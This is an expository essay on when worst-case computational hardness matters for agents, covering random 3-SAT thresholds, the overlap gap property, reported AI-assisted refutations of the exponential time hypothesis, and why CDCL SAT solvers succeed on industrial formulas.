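# When worst-case computational hardness matters for real agents: average-case, parameterized and approximation results and their limits

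## What worst-case hardness says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the inputs get larger. Many of its best-known results are negative. For thousands of problems, including scheduling and route planning, theorists have shown that if certain widely believed conjectures hold, no fast method gives the right answer on every input. Computer scientists call this *worst-case hardness*, because a method fails the test if it is slow or wrong on even one input, however odd.

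People, firms, animals and machines nevertheless handle problems of these kinds every day, and mostly do well enough. This does not contradict the theorems, but seeing why requires a careful reading of their exact terms.

### One small formula

A *problem*, in this field, is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs. An *instance* is one concrete input, such as one map of cities or one formula, and an *algorithm* is a procedure that takes any instance and returns an answer after finitely many steps. Most hardness results start from a problem called 3-SAT. Its instances consist of variables, which can be true or false, and of *clauses*, each of which joins three *literals* (variables or negated variables) with "or". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes all the clauses true at once. Here is an instance with three variables and four clauses, where ∨ means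 "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Three variables have 2³ = 8 possible assignments, and each clause fails under exactly one of them. The first clause fails only if all three variables are false, the second only if x alone is true, the third only if y alone is true, and the fourth only if all three are true. The other four assignments satisfy every clause, for instance the one with x and y true and z false, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the four other possible clauses on x, y and z would make it unsatisfiable.

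Trying every assignment settles any formula, but the number of assignments doubles with each new variable. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about forty trillion years. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps on inputs of length L is at most a constant times a fixed power of L, such as L² or L³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. Anyone can check, for example, that making x and y true and z false satisfies the four clauses above. Nobody knows a general way to give a comparably short proof of a "no".

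A problem can be in NP without being hard, because NP includes every problem in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of primality testing, which theorists had shown to be in NP by the mid-1970s and three researchers in Kanpur showed to be in P in 2002. The class PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. A typical example of the hardest problems in PSPACE is deciding whether a player has a winning strategy in a game of bounded length, where the player needs a good answer to every move the opponent could make throughout the game.

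These problems are linked by *reductions*. A reduction efficiently translates one problem's instances into another's while preserving the answer. For example, the formula above translates into a puzzle about points and lines. The puzzle has one point for each literal in each clause, twelve in all. A line joins any two points that come from the same clause or contradict each other, such as x and ¬x, which makes 23 lines. The goal is to find four points of which no two are joined. Such a set must include one literal from each clause and can't contain both a variable and its negation, so making the chosen literals true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields such a set. The same construction works for formulas of any size, so a fast algorithm for this puzzle, known as Independent Set, would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

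A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Cook, Karp and Levin proved this for satisfiability problems in the early 1970s. Since then, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem has been enough to prove it NP-hard.

### The quantifiers of a hardness theorem

The computer scientist Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, puts the content of NP-hardness in a footnote: if P ≠ NP, any algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on some inputs, or needs more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. With the quantifiers written out, this becomes:

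> If P ≠ NP, then for every algorithm A and every polynomial p there is an instance z on which A answers wrongly or takes more than p(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of z.

The instance z may depend on the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't identify an instance that is hard for all algorithms. No such instance exists, because for any formula, either a program that always prints "satisfiable" or one that always prints "unsatisfiable" is fast and correct. Hardness is a property of the whole infinite family of instances. Any one algorithm must also fail on infinitely many instances, since a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by storing the right answers in a table. But the theorem alone doesn't show how common these failures are, how long the shortest failing instance is, or whether any such instance ever arises in practice.

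Researchers have relaxed each of the theorem's requirements for an algorithm. Average-case analysis replaces success on *every instance* with success on most instances from a stated distribution, and smoothed analysis requires success on inputs slightly altered by random noise. Approximation algorithms need not be *exact*, and may return a tour that is, for example, up to 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Parameterized algorithms need not run in time polynomial in the *input size*. They may take time exponential in some other number k, and are fast when k is small. Game theorists have had some success by changing the *kind of solution* the algorithm must find. A correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow recommendations from a common source, is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, in which each player independently does best given what the others do.

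None of these approaches avoids hardness in every case. For some problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard, and some distributions appear to produce hard instances almost every time.

Polynomial time is only a rough proxy for speed. At n = 50, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps needs about 500,000 of them, while a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰ steps needs about 10¹⁷. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could therefore be too slow to be useful. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha similarly told Axios that a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice (*AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026).

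### Two assumptions, one of them in doubt

The theorem assumes P ≠ NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and credited the proof to one of its internal Claude models. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof leaves P versus NP itself open. It passed automated checks, but Anthropic wrote in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.

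P ≠ NP is also a fairly weak statement. It is compatible with a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^√n steps on n variables, which is about a thousand steps for 100 variables. To exclude such algorithms, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999, which states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. Hundreds of papers have derived lower bounds on running time from it.

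ETH is now probably false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had refuted it. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent divided by n tends to zero, so no constant ε can satisfy the hypothesis. The same algorithms work for clauses of any fixed width, so *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) treats SETH as refuted too. SETH is the stronger hypothesis that the time needed comes arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as clauses get wider.

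Some specialists are more guarded. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says that the preprints "claim to refute" ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that they were helping to organise an independent review. Enter.co reported in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* that they did not want their participation to be taken as a certification. Still, two proofs have been announced separately, and both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, so it would be surprising if both failed.

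Much of the theory built on ETH seems to need only light repair. Brunner and colleagues instead use the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any constant ε > 0. Reductions carry lower bounds over to other problems, but the more a reduction enlarges the instance, the weaker the resulting bound. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, the hypothesis rules out algorithms for the target problem that run in 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) steps on instances of size N. The puzzle about points and lines has three points per clause, so b = 1 and the bound is almost fully exponential. For the shortest tour through N points in the plane, b = 2 and the bound drops to roughly 2^√N, so NP-hard problems are far from equally hard even in the worst case.

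The refutation changes nothing for any formula that anyone will write down. For a million variables, log log n / √log n (with logarithms to base 2) is still about 0.97, before multiplying by the hidden constant. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, computed where the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods. Even after his improvements, his estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, while the observable universe holds roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. His paper is a single-author preprint written with the help of Claude models, but an error of many orders of magnitude would not change the conclusion. The hypothesis and its refutation both concern what happens as n goes to infinity, so an agent cannot use either to judge its chances of solving a finite formula.

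### What an agent faces

The question arises for theories of rational agents because they often define the rational act as the output of a computation, such as finding the best plan, updating beliefs by Bayes' rule or playing an equilibrium. All three are hard in the worst case. In the standard planning formalism, where actions switch facts on and off, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, and the small formula shows why. If a fair coin toss sets each of x, y and z, a network of simple "and" and "or" nodes can compute whether the formula holds. The probability that it holds is 4/8, the share of assignments that satisfy it, so a program that could compute such probabilities exactly for every network could also tell whether any formula is satisfiable. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty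 lies in finding one, which theorists measure with a different class, PPAD.

A worst-case hardness theorem covers every possible instance and counts any inexact answer as a failure. An agent meets only the instances that some process in the world generates, and its loss usually grows with the error: a delivery route 2 per cent longer than the best one uses about 2 per cent more fuel. The agent's time limit is stricter, though, because the theorem allows any polynomial running time, while the agent has a limited time for each instance that does not increase with the size of the problem.

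In the lecture slides *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden writes the main options as formulas. Let cost(A, z) be the time algorithm A takes on instance z, or the errors it makes.

- Worst case: the supremum of cost(A, z) over all instances z.
- Average case: the expectation of cost(A, z), with z drawn from one distribution.
- Hybrid: the supremum, over a set of possible distributions D, of the expected cost when z comes from D.

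The hybrid measure includes the other two as special cases. It is the average case when the set holds a single distribution and the worst case when the set holds every distribution. Most agents are somewhere in between because they only partly know where their problems come from.

### When the worst case is a good guide

Roughgarden considers a good worst-case guarantee the best thing an algorithm can have, because its users need not know which inputs they will meet. MergeSort, for example, takes on the order of n log n steps to sort any list of n items. This guarantee is a sound reason to prefer it to InsertionSort, which is faster on lists already in order but can take on the order of n² steps. He judges worst-case analysis by how well it serves three goals. It has been very successful in helping people invent algorithms, and has led to thousands of them. It ranks algorithms reliably for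 some problems but misleadingly for others. It predicts performance accurately only when an algorithm behaves much the same on all inputs of a given size.

Caching shows how badly worst-case analysis can mislead. A computer keeps k blocks of data, called *pages*, in fast memory. When a program requests a page that is not there, the machine must evict another to make room. Suppose k = 3 and the program uses four pages. For any deterministic eviction rule, an adversary can always request the one missing page, so every request is a miss. A policy that knew the future requests could keep misses to at most one request in three. By the worst-case measure, all deterministic rules are equally bad, but in practice evicting the page that has gone unused for longest (LRU) usually beats first-in, first-out. The adversary picks the input after seeing the algorithm, as the quantifiers of a hardness theorem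 permit.

Real programs tend to request the same pages they requested recently. Albers, Favrholdt and Giel built this into the analysis in 2005 by considering only sequences in which any w consecutive requests involve at most f(w) different pages. If f(w) is √w, then with a cache of k pages, LRU misses at most about one request in √k, or 1 per cent when k is 10,000. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower rate, and first-in, first-out does worse for some choices of f and k. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but over a narrower and more realistic set of inputs.

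Roughgarden finds the same gap between theory and practice in linear programming, clustering and neural network training. Almost every natural clustering objective is NP-hard, yet simple methods regularly find sensible groups. Researchers once dismissed training neural networks as intractable. He attributes this gap to worst-case analysis having no model of data except an adversary who knows the algorithm, a model he calls "rather paranoid" outside security. The criticism applies equally to NP-hardness, which is a worst-case statement about all algorithms.

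He also has doubts about the obvious remedy, averaging over a distribution of inputs. He argues that it makes sense when we understand the distribution in detail, the distribution is stable, and we don't need a general-purpose method. Otherwise it encourages brittle algorithms that fit one assumed distribution, which may be wrong, change over time, or differ between applications.

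## Random instances and the satisfiability threshold

One way to find out how hard a problem is on typical inputs is to generate inputs at random. The standard method for satisfiability is *random k-SAT*, which builds a formula from m clauses of k literals each, picking every literal uniformly and independently from n variables and their negations. The ratio α = m/n measures how tightly the clauses constrain the variables. Theorists usually fix k and α, let n grow, and ask which properties hold for *almost all* formulas, meaning with probability tending to 1.

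### How many clauses a random formula can bear

For k = 3, an assignment violates a random clause only if it makes all three literals false, which happens with probability 1/8. It therefore satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ · (7/8)^m = (2 · (7/8)^α)ⁿ

The expected number of solutions tends to zero if α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. The probability that a formula has any solution is at most this expected number, so almost no large formula above this ratio is satisfiable. This argument is called a *first-moment bound*, and Cook and Mitchell (1997) describe it as the easy bound in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*.

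In experiments, satisfiable formulas become rare well below the first-moment bound of 5.19. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, give the conjectured threshold as about 4.26. The first-moment bound is higher because a tiny minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average large even when almost every formula has none. At α = 4.5 and n = 1,000, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet theorists have proved that almost all large formulas at this ratio are unsatisfiable.

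Solutions occur in large groups because each one usually has many variables that can be changed individually. Suppose an assignment satisfies a random formula with α = 4.5. In about three-sevenths of the clauses, exactly one literal is true, so the clause depends on a single variable. There are on average 1.9 such clauses per variable, but by chance about one variable in seven has none and can change its value without violating any clause. With 1,000 variables, one solution has about 145 neighbouring solutions, and these have neighbours of their own.

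Better upper bounds come from counting only some of the solutions. Every satisfiable formula has at least one solution that fails if any single variable changes from false to true. Counting only these solutions lowers the bound to about 4.64. *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT*, an online table of proved bounds, lists 4.490 as the current best upper bound and 3.52 as the best lower bound. The lower bound comes from greedy algorithms that provably find solutions up to that ratio.

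Nobody has proved that 3-SAT has a fixed threshold. Friedgut showed in 1999 that for each n the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens within a narrow window of ratios, but his theorem allows the window to move as n grows. In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), Ding, Sly and Sun proved that for every k above some constant the window converges to the single value that physicists had already computed by a non-rigorous method. This value is 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, plus a term that vanishes as k grows, which is about half a clause per variable below the first-moment bound. For small k the evidence is mostly experimental. In 1993 Tishby, Troyansky and colleagues observed similar thresholds for every k from 2 to 6.

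### Where solvers slow down

Early work suggested that random formulas were easy. In 1979 Goldberg proved that DPLL, a backtracking search that sets one variable at a time and undoes its last choice when a clause becomes false, takes polynomial time on average on a certain distribution of formulas with clauses of varying length. Four years later Franco and Paull showed that this result was due to the distribution rather than to DPLL, because a constant number of randomly guessed assignments would almost always include one that satisfies the formula.

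Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), asked where the hard instances were if typical ones were easy. They generated random graphs and searched each for a Hamiltonian circuit, a round trip that visits every node once. The search ended quickly on graphs with few edges, where it ran out of options, and on graphs with many edges, where it found a circuit. The search effort rose steeply in between, near the number of edges at which the probability of a circuit jumps from almost 0 to almost 1. They found similar peaks for graph colouring and satisfiability, and for the travelling salesman problem when they varied the spread of the distances. The hard cases of graph colouring, which had a reputation for being easy, appeared once they had simplified away the trivial parts of each graph. The peak remained when they built graphs that were guaranteed to have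 a solution. They attributed it to near-solutions that differ widely, so that a search can nearly complete one before it has to start again.

They also conjectured that all NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems that are in NP) have such a boundary, and that problems in P have none, or have one only for instances of bounded size. The second conjecture is false. They had found no boundary for 2-SAT, which is in P, but mathematicians proved in 1992 that it has a sharp threshold at α = 1. A threshold in the existence of solutions therefore does not by itself show that a problem is hard.

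Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that random 3-SAT formulas are hard to test for satisfiability if the distribution and the ratio of clauses to variables, α, are chosen well. In their measurements of DPLL on formulas with 50 variables, which Cook and Mitchell reproduce, most formulas with α below 3 took very little search. Those with α above 6 took somewhat more, and those in between took far more than either. The peak of this *easy-hard-easy* pattern was close to the ratio at which half of the formulas are satisfiable. When a formula has many solutions, a search soon finds one, and when it has many clauses per variable, each wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold, a search can go a long way down a path before it fails.

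Random formulas above the threshold are easy only relative to those near it. Crawford and Auton found that the average work done by a refined DPLL solver on formulas with n variables grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the threshold and 2^(n/68) at higher ratios of clauses to variables. At 400 variables these factors are about 1.5 million and 60, but both grow exponentially. The shortest resolution proofs for random formulas at any fixed ratio above the threshold are also exponentially long.

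Difficulty also depends on the solver. In the 1990s, DPLL could not feasibly solve many formulas near the threshold with much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT, a local search method, repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables, sometimes the most helpful one and sometimes a random one. Cook and Mitchell report that it solved about half of the formulas its inventors generated with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, in about an hour each. Only about half of such formulas are satisfiable, so WalkSAT probably solved most of those. However, it cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Gent and Walsh (1994) also found rare formulas well inside the "easy" satisfiable region that took DPLL an extremely long time, although solvers with better backtracking seem to handle them.

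### How the solutions break into clusters

For large k, random k-SAT formulas almost always have solutions up to a ratio of clauses to variables of about 2^k ln 2. Coja-Oghlan's Fix, the polynomial-time algorithm with the best proven guarantee, finds them only up to about 2^k ln k / k. Nobody knows how to find solutions efficiently between these two ratios.

Physicists explain the gap by how the solutions are arranged. At low ratios, almost all solutions belong to one connected cluster, and a search can move between them by small changes. Near 2^k ln k / k, where Fix stops working, this cluster splits into exponentially many clusters that lie far apart, each with a tiny share of the solutions. At still higher ratios, a few clusters hold most of the remaining solutions, and beyond the threshold there are no solutions.

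Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved part of this picture in 2008. They called a variable *frozen* in a solution if every solution that gives it a different value also differs in a constant fraction of all the variables. Once the clusters form, almost every variable is frozen in almost every solution. A local search that sets such a variable wrongly can't correct the mistake by changing only a few variables. But clustering alone proves nothing about algorithms, and the 2025 survey *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* describes it as only a hypothetical explanation of hardness.

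### The overlap gap property

In 2014, Gamarnik and Sudan developed a proof technique from this geometric picture. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) defines a problem as having the *overlap gap property* if there are two distances ν₁ < ν₂ such that any two near-optimal solutions are either at most ν₁ or at least ν₂ apart. For formulas, the distance is the fraction of variables on which two assignments differ. The technique applies to *stable* algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

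1. Draw a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time with fresh random ones. After m replacements the formula is independent of the original.
2. Prove that, for almost all such sequences, no solution of any later formula lies at a distance between ν₁ and ν₂ from a solution of the original.
3. Prove that solutions of the first and last formulas are at least ν₂ apart.
4. Run the algorithm on every formula in the sequence, and measure how far each output is from the first output. This distance starts at zero. If the algorithm always succeeds, it ends at ν₂ or more.
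5. Because the algorithm is stable, each step changes the distance by less than ν₂ − ν₁, so some output falls inside the gap. There are no solutions in the gap, so the algorithm failed at least once.

The argument doesn't depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP. It covers algorithms that set each variable using only nearby clauses, and *low-degree polynomials*, which compute each output variable as a polynomial of degree at most D in 0/1 inputs that record which literal is in each position. Many standard methods, including the first phase of Fix, fit this description at least approximately.

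For random k-SAT the basic argument is too weak, because it requires that no pair of solutions lie in the gap, which is true only above about half the satisfiability threshold. Bresler and Huang instead showed that a stable algorithm would have to produce a more complicated pattern of many solutions with prescribed overlaps, and they ruled that pattern out. They proved that low-degree polynomials fail above about 4.911 times the ratio that Fix reaches, even when allowed to get a small fraction of the variables wrong and leave a small fraction of the clauses violated. The table gives the leading terms of the main ratios and their values for k = 100.

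| Clause ratio α | What happens there | As a multiple of 2^k, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| constant × 2^k / k | DPLL starts to need exponential time | about 0.01 × the constant |
| 2^k ln k / k | clusters form, and Fix stops working | 0.046 |
| 4.911 × 2^k ln k / k | low-degree polynomials provably fail | 0.226 |
| ½ × 2^k ln 2 | the basic overlap gap appears | 0.347 |
| 2^k ln 2 | solutions disappear | 0.693 |

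The theorem holds only for sufficiently large k. Judging by the leading terms, its bound is below the satisfiability threshold only for k ≥ 22, so the theorem does not apply to 3-SAT. It also rules out only polynomials that almost never fail, but a user would be happy with a method that succeeds half the time.

Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, removed the second limitation. They proved that, for random k-SAT in a suitable range of ratios, polynomials of any degree that grows more slowly than n succeed with probability tending to zero. Theorists often treat polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for all algorithms that run in time roughly e^D, so this is evidence that the search takes exponential time. The correspondence is heuristic, and Huang and Sellke note that it has known exceptions. If the refutations of ETH hold up, the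 search takes slightly less than exponential time, for random formulas too.

### Easy problems with the same gap

The overlap gap property does not imply that a problem is hard for every algorithm. The classic counterexample is random XOR-SAT, in which each clause requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. Random XOR-SAT formulas have the gap, but each clause is a linear equation modulo 2, so *Gaussian elimination* can solve them, taking on the order of n³ steps. It uses one equation to remove a variable from all the others and repeats this until the system is trivial. The proof doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because the method is unstable, meaning that changing a single equation can change a large share of the answer.

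*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows that finding the shortest path between two points in a random graph is easy even though the problem has the overlap gap. Most researchers had treated XOR-SAT, an earlier counterexample, as an algebraic oddity, but the shortest-path problem has no special algebra. Two almost-shortest paths that shared half their edges would create a short cycle near one of the endpoints, and such graphs have few short cycles. Any two different almost-shortest paths therefore share hardly any edges. Standard algorithms still find shortest paths quickly, and even polynomials of degree about log n / log log n solve the problem on almost all of these graphs.

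Huang and Sellke replied that the shortest-path gap is much less reliable than the gap in random k-SAT. The shortest-path gap is absent with probability of order log log n / log n, whereas the k-SAT gap is absent with exponentially small probability. They suggest treating a gap as evidence of hardness only if the probability that it is absent is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. This rule would exclude shortest paths but not XOR-SAT, which they accept as an exception. Li and Schramm also question the focus on stable algorithms, arguing that these are a poor choice if a little noise completely changes the near-optimal solutions. They suggest that theorists might try to rule out linear programming and other unstable methods.

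The disagreement was still open in 2026. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) treats shortest paths as a counterexample to any general link between the overlap gap and hardness, but accepts the results for particular classes of algorithms. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that stable algorithms fail on a different search problem without using an overlap gap. The most relevant extension for an agent that must act before it knows the whole problem is to *online* algorithms, which commit to each choice before seeing the rest of the input. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) cites half a dozen recent papers that use similar geometric arguments to show the limits of online algorithms.

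The evidence that random k-SAT is hard at large k is therefore good but incomplete. Many different methods stop finding solutions at about the same ratio of clauses to variables, and proofs show that a broad class of them can't succeed at much higher ratios. But these proofs would not apply to a method that exploited some structure nobody has noticed, as Gaussian elimination exploits the linear structure of XOR formulas.

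### From random formulas to an agent's problems

Hard instances can be common even when no adversary constructs them. At the right ratio of clauses to variables, a simple random procedure routinely produces formulas that are too hard for backtracking search. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor hoped that computer scientists would develop "phase diagrams" that an agent could use to predict how hard its next problem would be.

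The ratio of clauses to variables, α, predicts how hard an agent's problems are only if they come from the distribution behind the diagram, because the ratio alone doesn't determine how hard an individual formula is. For example, a hard random formula with 400 variables and 1,704 clauses has α = 4.26. Adding 3,000 new variables and 1,000 clauses, each on three of the new variables, lowers the ratio to about 0.8, well inside the easy region, but the formula is as hard as before. Conversely, a formula in which every clause contains at least one variable without a negation is easy at any ratio, because setting all variables to true satisfies it.

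Less contrived changes also matter. Bayardo and Schrag generated 3-SAT formulas in which every literal occurs equally often. Cook and Mitchell report that this moved the transition from about 4.3 to about 3.6 and made the formulas near it significantly harder for DPLL. A real scheduling problem differs from a random formula in far more ways than this, so a scheduler can infer almost nothing from the 4.26 threshold.

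The easy-hard-easy pattern may carry over better than the numbers, because agents partly choose how tight their problems are. Drawing up an exam timetable amounts to colouring a graph, with time slots as the colours. To show that 12 slots are the minimum, a planner must find a timetable with 12 and prove that none exists with 11, and these two problems lie on either side of the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. A planner who is content with 14 slots may never come near that boundary, but if each slot is expensive, the planner has a reason to use fewer and so move back towards it.

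## Why SAT solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Random formulas with a few hundred variables were often too hard for the backtracking solvers of the 1990s. Modern solvers routinely solve practical formulas with millions of variables, such as those used to check chip designs or test software. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, write that this success has perplexed theorists and solver developers for two decades. A better search method, which researchers understand well, explains part of it. The rest of the explanation must lie in the formulas themselves, but researchers know much less about what the easy ones have in common.

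### How a solver learns from a conflict

Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), an extension of the DPLL backtracking search. A formula with six variables and seven clauses is enough to show how it works:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬c ∨ e
3. ¬d ∨ ¬e
4. c ∨ f
5. ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬f
6. a ∨ b
7. a ∨ ¬b

The solver begins with guesses, called *decisions*. Suppose it sets a, then b, then c to true. Clause 1 now has only one literal left that could make it true, so d must be true. Clause 2 forces e to be true in the same way. These forced steps are called *unit propagation*. They make clause 3 false, which is a *conflict*.

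DPLL would now undo its last decision. CDCL first finds the reason for the conflict, using a rule called *resolution*. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, resolution combines their remaining literals into a new clause that must also hold. Resolving clause 3 with clause 2 on e gives ¬c ∨ ¬d, and resolving that with clause 1 on d gives ¬a ∨ ¬c. The solver adds ¬a ∨ ¬c to the formula, which rules out making a and c true together, whatever the value of b.

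Since b was not involved in the conflict, the solver jumps back past it to the point where only a had a value. The learned clause then forces c to be false, clause 4 forces f to be true, and clause 5 fails. Resolving clauses 5 and 4 gives ¬a ∨ c, and resolving that with the learned clause gives ¬a. So a must be false, but then clauses 6 and 7 require b to be both true and false, which means the formula is unsatisfiable.

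DPLL would have tried b as false next and run into the same two failures again. With twenty irrelevant decisions between a and c instead of one, it could repeat those failures about a million times.

CDCL solvers also *restart* from time to time. They drop all their decisions but keep the learned clauses, then begin again, usually with variables that took part in recent conflicts. Zulkoski and colleagues measured the effect on 2,145 formulas from one program-testing tool. The solver took 18.1 seconds on average without restarts, 8.6 seconds with a standard restart schedule, and 6.1 seconds when it restarted after every conflict. The researchers do not expect this ranking to hold for all kinds of formula.

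The example reached a contradiction in six resolution steps, including the last two, which combine clauses 6 and 7 and then use ¬a. A derivation like this is called a *resolution proof* of unsatisfiability. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, explain that every CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula implicitly builds one. So the running time can't be much less than the length of the shortest resolution proof, no matter how the solver picks variables or when it restarts.

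### Three decades of solvers on the same machines

The SAT Competition tests solvers on a new set of formulas every year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable, within 5,000 seconds each. The 2026 winner solved 276 under the same time limit, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by a research group that took part. The formulas were different, so the lower number does not mean that solvers got worse. More hardware helped only a little in 2026. A solver that had 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula, or 32 times as much processor time, solved 301.

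The competition is not a random sample of industrial work either. The organisers look for challenging formulas, and the competitors submit many of them.

*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) compares old and new solvers on the same machines to separate the effect of better solvers from that of faster computers. The table shows how many formulas some of these solvers solved in two competition sets of 400 each.

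| Solver | 2022 set | 2023 set |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm (1992), DPLL | 14 | 51 |
| Grasp (1997), early CDCL | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001), CDCL | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2008), CDCL | 190 | 141 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021), CDCL | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023), CDCL | 272 | 285 |

Most of the progress is due to software. Clause learning alone was not enough, since Grasp, one of the first solvers to use it, did worse than the older DPLL solver. Later solvers added much faster propagation, better rules for picking variables, and methods for simplifying the formula before and during the search. The comparison may somewhat understate the performance of the oldest programs, which needed patches to run on modern machines.

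The ranking also depends on the formulas. The 2023 winner was far ahead on the 2023 set but behind Kissat-MAB on the 2022 set. Biere and colleagues ask whether teams had submitted formulas that suited their own methods.

### Backdoors and communities

A *strong backdoor* is a set of variables such that, for every assignment to them, unit propagation alone decides whether the rest of the formula is satisfiable. A formula with a strong backdoor of 20 variables needs at most 2²⁰ trial assignments. A *weak backdoor* is a set of variables for which at least one assignment lets unit propagation find a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have one.

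Zulkoski and colleagues compared backdoors and several other explanations on about 7,000 formulas. In the application formulas where they could find weak backdoors, these contained about 3 per cent of the variables on average. In a formula with 100,000 variables, that is 3,000, far too many to try every setting. They considered it infeasible even to find a useful upper limit on the size of strong backdoors. They also defined a looser kind of backdoor, which lets the solver learn clauses and restart while it branches only on the backdoor variables. The smallest such backdoors they found in the application formulas averaged 35 per cent of the variables.

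They then tested how well each property predicts the logarithm of the solving time. On application formulas, statistical models that combined a formula's size with one of these properties explained the following shares of the variation: 4 per cent for weak backdoors, 5 per cent for treewidth (a measure of how close the formula's graph is to a tree), 6 per cent for community structure and 14 per cent for the more generous backdoors. Because many of these properties are hard to compute, each figure comes from a different subset of the formulas. The best combination of five features explained 29 per cent. Predictions were far better for the formulas from the single program-testing tool, but there the numbers of variables and clauses alone explained 84 per cent, so formulas from one source may be predictable just because they are alike.

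*Community structure* looked more promising. It is measured on a graph with a node for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. A formula has high *modularity* if its variables fall into groups, or communities, with many lines inside each group and few between groups. Modularity is the share of lines inside groups, minus the share expected in a random graph whose nodes have the same numbers of lines. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) found that modularity is high in most industrial formulas and low in random ones. In Zulkoski and colleagues' data, modularity averaged 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random ones. Ansótegui and colleagues also found that learned clauses tend to connect different communities, so the solver gradually destroys the structure that is supposed to help it.

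Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity does not make a formula easy. Any formula can be copied a hundred times, with separate variables for each copy. No clause connects the copies, so the combined formula has a modularity of at least 0.99, but it is satisfiable exactly when the original is. SAT therefore remains NP-hard on highly modular formulas, and Mull and colleagues proved the same for a wide class of similar measures.

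They also studied a random model in which each clause lies within one community with probability p and otherwise takes its variables from different communities. They proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10), almost all unsatisfiable formulas in this model have only exponentially long resolution proofs, even when p is high. CDCL therefore takes exponential time on them.

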